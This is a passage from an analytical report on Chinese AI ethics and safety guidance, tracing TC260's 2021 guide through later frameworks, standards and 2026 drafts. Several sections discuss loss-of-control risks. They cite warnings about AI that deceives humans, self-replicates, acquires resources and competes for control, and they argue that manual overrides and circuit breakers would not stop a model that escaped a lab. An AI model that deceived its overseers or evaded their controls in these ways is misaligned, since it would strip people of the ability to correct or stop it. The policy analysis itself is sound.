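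The advice to explain a product's functions and limitations helps prevent careless use but does not address crime, and it may show criminals the product's weaknesses. Neither SESEC nor Freshfields describes a duty on companies to look for criminal users.

### Weapons of mass destruction and capability thresholds

None of the white papers discusses whether AI could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and the accounts of the 2021 guide do not mention it either. CESI's 2018 paper mentions nuclear technology only as a comparison. TC260's "killer bees" are weapons that contain AI, which is a different problem from AI that tells a beginner how to make nerve gas. The 2022 standard on gene recognition data protects people's genetic information and does not address virus design.

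The documents also have no capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must take extra precautions, whatever the product is for. For example, a company might have to restrict a model once tests show that it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. TC260's principle of classification instead sorts AI by the maturity of the technology and the security needs of its field of use. Under that principle, a homework chatbot would probably get light treatment even if it could also explain how to culture anthrax, because its field of use would still be education.

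CESI's planned risk levels have a similar limit. They would apply to products, so a laboratory could train a very capable model and use it internally for a year without having a product to assess. TC260's proposed catalogue of highly dangerous AI would have suited such a case better, because it was meant to cover technologies as well as products, but nobody filled it.

The Asilomar principles and the European guidelines also lack capability thresholds, so these gaps are not peculiar to China. However, the Asilomar principles warn against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and TC260 made such an assumption when it ruled out deep learning as a route to AGI. AI systems in 2019 could give a would-be bomb maker little help beyond what a search engine provided, so it was reasonable for the committee to pay attention to products already on sale, such as door locks and smart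 speakers.

Some people in China were already thinking about the wider problem. Wang's reasons why existing governance might fail included "technological terrorism" and the belief that innovation should have no forbidden areas. The keywords of Wang's article include *zhihui zhishi* (致毁知识), knowledge that leads to destruction. A standards committee that accepted this idea would have had to consider whether some models should not exist or should stay secret, which is very different from its normal work of helping companies make and sell products.

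### Early warning or political control

One can read these documents as early official notice of the risks of advanced AI. TC260's 2019 white paper followed Xi Jinping's call for risk prevention within about a year. CESI warned of unforeseen consequences for humanity and demanded that design goals match the interests of most people, and TC260 remarked on systems whose behaviour becomes hard to predict after deployment. The strongest evidence for this reading is TC260's draft category of out-of-control risk, which appeared two years before ChatGPT.

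The other reading is that "controllable" mostly meant reliable products, dependable supplies and a stable society. The plainest example is CAICT, which in DigiChina's excerpts calls for the "secure and controllable" development of sensors, chips and basic algorithms to solve a "stranglehold" problem, meaning that foreign suppliers could cut China off. A chip can be controllable in this sense and still run a program that nobody understands. CAICT also wanted to keep the effects of new technology on industry and society within a "controllable range". According to TC260, the central bank's technology plan used much the same phrase about AI in finance. Both uses are about regulators controlling a market rather than people controlling a machine that resists them.

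MERICS argues that the Communist Party puts state control and political security above individual rights, and that "societal security" in China's 2019 governance principles implies stability as the party defines it. CESI's 2021 white paper fits this account, since CSET's translators describe some of its case studies as applications of AI in mass surveillance. A city government that uses AI this way may consider it fully under control.

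However, this evidence is mostly about the party's aims and the policy language around the standards. It does not explain TC260's own definition of controllability, which would apply equally to a smart speaker in a democracy. MERICS itself accepts that genuine concern for AI ethics exists in China alongside surveillance and ethnic profiling.

Product reliability best explains most passages about control in the three white papers, with social stability and national independence in the background. The 2021 guide is harder to explain that way, because a manual override has no obvious political use and costs the manufacturer money. It therefore supports the early-warning reading better than the longer and more famous white papers do, at least for unpredictability and the lack of means to intervene. There is little evidence for that reading on escape until TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework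 v1.0* (2024), which warns that AI might one day try to seize control from humans.

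## Legal force and later use of the guidance

The 2021 guide was voluntary when it appeared and still is. Freshfields described it in January 2021 as "not formally binding", but also mistakenly called it a non-mandatory national standard, which ranks above a practice guide.

Voluntary guidance can still have an effect if lawmakers copy it, regulators use it as a benchmark, companies adopt it, or later drafters build on it. For the 2021 guide, there is firm evidence only that later drafters built on it. A TC260 draft from January 2026 refers to the guide.

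### The personal information precedent

Freshfields thought people might later see the guide as a first step towards enforceable regulation. It compared the guide with the Personal Information Security Specification, which TC260 introduced in 2017 as a voluntary standard on how companies should handle personal data. According to Freshfields, the Specification formed the basis of the draft Personal Information Protection Law of October 2020. The law took effect in the second half of 2021. Freshfields also noted that the State Council's 2017 AI plan had proposed eventual regulation.

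The Specification and the 2021 guide both came from TC260, so the comparison is reasonable, but the Specification was much easier to turn into law. It was a recommended national standard, and some of its rules were precise. For example, MERICS reports that the 2020 edition requires companies to get people's explicit consent before collecting their biometric data. Legislators could copy that rule almost unchanged, but they would need to do far more work to turn the guide's open-ended advice to keep reducing ethical risk into law.

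MERICS gives consumers much of the credit for stricter rules on personal data. When Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2018 that Chinese people were willing to trade privacy for convenience, he drew intense criticism online. In August 2019, users of the face-swapping app ZAO objected to its handling of their data almost as soon as it came out. Regulators told the company to take corrective action, and the authorities soon required online services to label the kind of content ZAO produced. MERICS doesn't mention any voluntary standard as a step between the complaints and the new rule.

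According to MERICS, China's data rules restrict companies but leave the government almost free to collect and use personal data for policing and public security. An AI ethics law modelled on these rules might bind a bank but exempt the police. The 2021 guide is useful partly because its strictest advice, against relying on AI alone, covers public services and welfare as well as finance, and such a law could lose that wider coverage.

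The guide's advice had not become law by early 2025, as it would have if AI ethics had followed the same timetable as personal data. The State Council's legislative plan of May 2024 included preparations to submit an AI bill to the national legislature, but by March 2025 the legislature's standing committee was promising only more research on AI legislation. In April 2025, CCID was still recommending that China draft a comprehensive AI law at a suitable time. China had by then issued narrower regulations on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the labelling of AI content, but CCID does not trace any of them to the guide.

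### The gap between principles and practice

MERICS was much less hopeful than Freshfields. In June 2021 it found a large gap between China's broad ethical principles and what companies and officials did. Baidu, Tencent and the facial recognition company Megvii had published principles on matters such as human oversight and privacy, but few companies had turned such commitments into procedures.

Megvii was one of the exceptions, at least on paper. It had an AI ethics committee that was supposed to investigate problems, receive reports from whistleblowers and advise the board, but one of the international members Megvii listed said he had never joined. MERICS could not establish whether the committee had changed anything.

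Healthcare had more rules than most sectors, with about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. These treated medical AI mainly as equipment and focused on data security, which left bias largely unaddressed. Hospitals had ethics committees, but the committees had no authority over the technology firms that developed most of the AI. In several provinces and cities, the committees also had no members with technical knowledge of AI.

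Self-driving cars are the best evidence against a purely pessimistic reading. After several fatal accidents in China and abroad, the government gave safety more weight. In February 2020 its economic planning agency lowered its market-share targets for autonomous vehicles, and regulators had already issued rules for road tests. Officials and companies face less pressure to act on biased programs, because a rejected applicant may never find out about the bias, whereas a crash is hard to hide and easy to blame on the car.

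The most damaging evidence concerns surveillance. MERICS links Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk to software for tracking ethnic minorities, and reports that Alibaba developed facial recognition that could identify Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang. Yitu, Megvii and SenseTime also contributed to CESI's 2021 white paper. The government was often a customer of these companies, so they had a financial reason not to apply their principles to its orders.

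The MERICS findings show the obstacles the guide faced, but they cannot show that it failed, because MERICS published them only five months after the guide and most of the evidence is older. MERICS accepts that other countries have a similar gap but considers China's particularly wide.

The gap appears to have persisted. In 2025, CCID listed ethics reviews that had become a formality as one cause of loss of control. It suggested linking companies' access to finance and government contracts to their record on ethics. That could give a voluntary guide considerable force without a new law, because companies that ignored it might lose government contracts.

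### Evidence that anyone used the guide

There are no known cases of a company adopting the 2021 guide, a court relying on it or a regulator citing it in a penalty. This is limited evidence that the guide went unused, because a company can follow a guide without announcing it, and a court has little reason to cite voluntary advice when a law covers the same dispute. In 2019, before the guide existed, for example, a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over facial recognition at its entrance and later won.

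The clearest reference to the 2021 guide outside TC260 is in CCID's presentation, which sorts China's rules on AI ethics into laws, ministry regulations and industry documents. It calls the industry documents "important compliance references" (重要合规参考) and lists three: the 2021 guide, the ethical norms that an expert committee issued later that year, and TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI. CCID's policy institute also advises companies on compliance, so its staff may well have recommended the guide to clients.

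The companies that CCID consulted wanted to know how registering a large model related to registering an algorithm, and how the rules on personal information, fair algorithms and data security fitted together. None of the requests that CCID reports was about the guide. The companies probably spent most of their effort on rules that regulators could enforce.

Some companies set up the kind of oversight the guide encourages. Zhou Jingren, a senior AI executive at Alibaba, said in May 2026 that the company had established an ethics committee for large language models from the outset, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based international organisation. He did not attribute the committee to the guide, and Chinese scholars such as Guo Rui had long urged companies to create such bodies.

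### Tracing the guide in later TC260 documents

A citation shows that the drafters knew the guide and wanted their readers to use it. A shared idea is much weaker evidence that they drew on the guide, because ideas such as manual controls and fairness also appear in European guidelines and other texts that Chinese drafters had read.

| Document | Cites the 2021 guide? | Closest resemblance |
|---|---|---|
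| TC260-003, February 2024 | No | Explaining a service's limitations |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | No known citation | Loss of control as an ethical risk |
| GB/T 45654, April 2025 | No | Explaining a service's limitations |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | No known citation | Ways for people to intervene |
| Draft on AI application security, January 2026 | Yes, twice | Records of key decisions |
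| TC260-005, May 2026 | No known citation | Four of the five kinds of risk |

CESI provides some continuity, as it heads the list of drafting organisations in TC260-003, GB/T 45654 and the January 2026 draft. Yao Xiangzhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting appear near the top of all three lists of individual drafters, but it is not known whether any of them worked on the 2021 guide.

### The 2024 requirements for generative AI

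TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) is not a national standard either, but it has much more practical force than the 2021 guide. It supports a 2023 regulation on generative AI. Providers who have to register a service under that regulation should assess the service by TC260's method and submit a report. A company that ignores TC260-003 may have trouble registering its chatbot, whereas ignoring the 2021 guide carried no obvious penalty.

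The scholar Jia Kai probably helped draft TC260-003, which he considered the first national document to set out the substance of an algorithm security assessment. The same name appears in the list of drafters, and his university is among the drafting organisations.

TC260-003 also covers dangers that the white papers of 2018–2021 left out. TC260 tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". It also tells them to watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The guidance partly overlaps with the Asilomar principle on self-improving and self-copying AI, which TC260 had omitted from its 2019 survey.

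However, the document does not explain how an assessor could check whether a provider has been cautious, so a provider could claim to have complied after holding one meeting about self-copying AI. The prescribed assessment covers training data, generated content and refusals to answer.

There is no documentation that this passage came from the 2021 guide. The only normative reference in TC260-003 is a standard on information security terms.

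TC260-003 became the basis for a recommended national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The national standard omits the passage, and its requirements do not mention self-copying, self-modification or AI that deceives people. Its reference list includes a 2023 practice guide on labelling but not the 2021 guide.

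The new standard is far more specific about content. An assessor needs at least 2,000 test questions and checks the answers for 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. A service can pass with up to 10 percent of its sampled answers containing a listed risk. The list does not name weapon designs, though a general entry for illegal content could cover them.

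The drafters may have dropped the less formal document's passage on long-term risks, including its warning about loss of control, because a national standard needs testable requirements. GB/T 45654 gives expected results for its requirements, and "caution" has no obvious expected result. The drafters may also have thought that such risks belonged in the governance framework that TC260 had published in the meantime.

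### The governance frameworks of 2024 and 2025

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework, a general guide, lists risks and suggests remedies for each. It places uncontrollable AI under "ethical risks", next to discrimination and disruption of the social order. This classification may have come from the 2021 guide, which also treated loss of control as an ethical matter, but the framework is not known to cite it.

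The remedies for ethical risks are weak against an AI system that seeks power. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, which does nothing to prevent power-seeking. The other is to equip AI in key sectors, such as government and healthcare, with emergency controls, but these might not apply to a model that copied itself out of a company's research laboratory.

Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 made a more promising proposal to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" and to require safety protection throughout their life cycles. The earlier documents had no capability thresholds. TC260 did not say where the threshold should be or how to measure reasoning, so the proposal still needed much more work.

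Version 1.0 also describes how AI could help non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 recommended tracing the end users of AI systems and keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training.

#### What version 2.0 added

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, this version adds a category for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, including lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. It also sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, where people use it and on what scale.

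Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the later version covers catastrophic risks in more depth than version 1.0. In it, TC260 acknowledged that training can give a model knowledge relevant to weapons. It also warned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers.

One remedy they quote is to exclude sensitive data from training, which TC260 had already recommended in 2024. This would not be enough for a system that can look up information. A developer could remove every paper on nerve agents from the training data, and the system might still find one online and explain it to a user. The developer would also have to restrict what the system can look up and which questions it will answer.

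TC260's language on loss of control is unusually direct for a standards committee. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a warning that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. An appendix on trustworthy AI calls for control systems at critical stages so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". TC260 suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

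A circuit breaker automatically stops a system that crosses a set limit, while a one-click control needs a person to notice the danger and act. Both would help if a factory robot started moving too fast. Like the manual controls in the 2021 guide, though, they would do little against the kind of escape that version 2.0 describes.

Chinese experts praised the change. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" in governance logic, and Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Both were probably involved in the standards work themselves, since people with the same names helped draft TC260-003 (Hong) and GB/T 45654 (Wang).

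Sheehan and Singer were more measured, pointing out that the framework is not legally binding, that control of political content had so far driven China's binding AI rules, and that Beijing still gave more weight to development than to risk.

#### From framework to standard

The frameworks have influenced later standards much faster than the 2021 guide did. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) dates the draft for comment to 15 July 2026, ten months after version 2.0.

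These links are well documented. Both SESEC and Sheehan and Singer connect the grading standard with version 2.0. It is less certain whether the standard drew on TC260's 2019 principle of classification, which also called for stricter standards in sensitive fields. Many regulators grade risks, so the drafters could have taken the idea from elsewhere.

### The January 2026 draft

The only known citation of the 2021 guide in a later TC260 document is in a draft practice guide from January 2026, the general rules for the safe use of AI. TC260 addresses it to organisations in every sector. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide which patients doctors should see first. Under the draft, it would plan the project roughly as follows:

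1. Weigh the system's effects on ethical security, economic benefit and society, and decide whether the project is necessary and reasonable. For the ethical effects, a note refers the hospital to the 2021 guide.
2. Identify the security risks with the help of Framework 2.0.
3. Assign the system to one of five risk levels.
4. Rate the safety capability of each organisation that will build or run the system. If the system is at level four and the supplier only at level three, the supplier has to improve or the hospital has to replace it.
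5. Plan a one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown.
6. Name the person with primary responsibility for safety, and record key decisions such as the choice of model and data.

Five years after the guide was published, TC260 still regarded it as its reference on ethical effects. The guide covered everything from research to use in 2021, but the draft uses it only for the first decision, whether to go ahead, and relies on Framework 2.0 for the detailed study of risk.

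It is unclear whether an organisation that claims to follow the draft must also follow the 2021 guide. An annex lists the guide as a normative reference, and the draft states that the content of such references is indispensable, but the note itself uses only the softer "refer to". Both documents are voluntary, so the question would matter mainly if a contract required compliance.

Several other passages resemble the guide without citing it. One, on keeping records of key decisions, extends the 2021 duty on developers to deployment choices. Under another, operators should have an easy-to-use manual shutdown wherever AI shares a physical space with people, in case the system goes out of control.

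The draft also takes an original approach to disputes over responsibility. It encourages organisations to arrange unconditional relief in advance for people whom AI might seriously injure. For example, a patient could receive help immediately while the hospital and the supplier argued about blame. This addresses the most urgent part of the problem but doesn't settle who should pay in the end.

No final version of the draft is publicly known, but TC260 continued the series. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) reports drafts for healthcare and education in June. The healthcare draft keeps physicians as the decision-makers in medical practice. This closely resembles the 2021 guide, which advised against relying on AI alone in both fields, but a medical regulator could easily have reached the same rule independently.

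### TC260-005 and the status of the old guide

TC260 released its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (TC260-005) on 19 May 2026. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) dates the draft to 17 April and the deadline for comments to 26 April, a shorter consultation than the roughly two months the committee had allowed for its standard on machine learning algorithms. The drafters included Tsinghua University, CESI, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

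The text changed between the draft and the final version. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026) lists five risk categories and six principles in the draft. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), which translates the committee's official summary of the final version, lists six kinds of impact and nine principles. The nine principles are human well-being, the right to life, fairness, appropriate management of risk, transparency, privacy and security, human control and trustworthiness, agile shared governance, and inclusive benefits.

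The six impacts overlap with the five risks of the 2021 guide. The pairings below are an interpretation.

| Risk in the 2021 guide | Nearest impact in TC260-005 |
|---|---|
| Infringement | Harm to life, health and fundamental rights |
| Discrimination | Polarisation and discrimination |
| Social risk | Disruption of public order |
| Responsibility | None |
| Loss of control | Challenge to human dominance |
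| None | Over-reliance and social disconnection |
| None | Pressure on the environment |

The most surprising omission is responsibility, which CESI had made one of two main principles in 2018. It is still reflected in practical measures for developers, who should keep their work traceable and, under the April draft, log their design decisions.

Some of the duties resemble those in the 2021 guide. Service providers should guarantee a right to opt out, which is close to the earlier duty to offer alternatives without AI. The new right may be narrower, because a bank could let a customer refuse its AI adviser without offering her a human one, whereas the 2021 guide asked for another way to get the service.

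The April draft also introduced a new rule that developers should not build AI mainly to replace human workers. Compliance would be hard to check, since a company could say that its main aim was speed and still dismiss hundreds of workers. The official summary of the final version does not include the rule.

SESEC reports that TC260-005 puts national interest and social order ahead of individual well-being, but the official summary lists human well-being first among its principles, followed by "Life Above All Else". The order of a list is not necessarily a ranking, but the difference could matter in practice. For example, a city that wanted to monitor every metro passenger would find more support in SESEC's version.

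TC260-005 is voluntary, like its predecessor. The World Internet Conference describes it as a reference document based on principles, and SESEC expects companies to use it to reduce the cost and risk of complying with existing law.

TC260-005 does not appear to replace the 2021 guide. Neither the official summary nor the reports of the release mention a withdrawal, and the two documents belong to different series. The 2021 guide has a practice guide number, TC260-PG-20211A, while TC260-005 is numbered like TC260-003, which the committee issued as a technical document. The April draft had a chapter of normative references that may cite the 2021 guide, but the published accounts do not give the chapter's contents. Both documents deal with *lunli anquan* and come from the same committee, but so far TC260-005 is not documented as a revision of the guide.

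The newer document will probably replace the older one in practice, because it covers chatbots and AI agents and comes with a promise of regular updates. If TC260 finishes the January 2026 draft, the simplest change would be to refer readers to TC260-005 for ethical effects.

### A binding rule from other ministries

AI ethics moved towards regulation in 2026, as Freshfields had expected, but through a different channel. On 3 April the industry ministry and nine other government departments issued trial rules on AI ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The reviews focus on human well-being, fairness, and controllability and trustworthiness.

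Xinhua calls the document a guideline, while CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* treats it as a regulation. Under the earlier draft that CSET translated, companies, universities and other organisations that develop AI would have to set up an ethics review committee or use an outside one. This duty is much firmer than anything in the 2021 guide because an inspector can easily check whether a committee exists. Megvii's experience suggests that inspectors should also check whether the committee has ever met.

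The themes match those of TC260's guide, but no source connects the two. CCID's 2025 overview points to a more likely origin, the existing trial measures on ethics reviews for science and technology in general. The ministries could have extended those measures to AI without using the guide.
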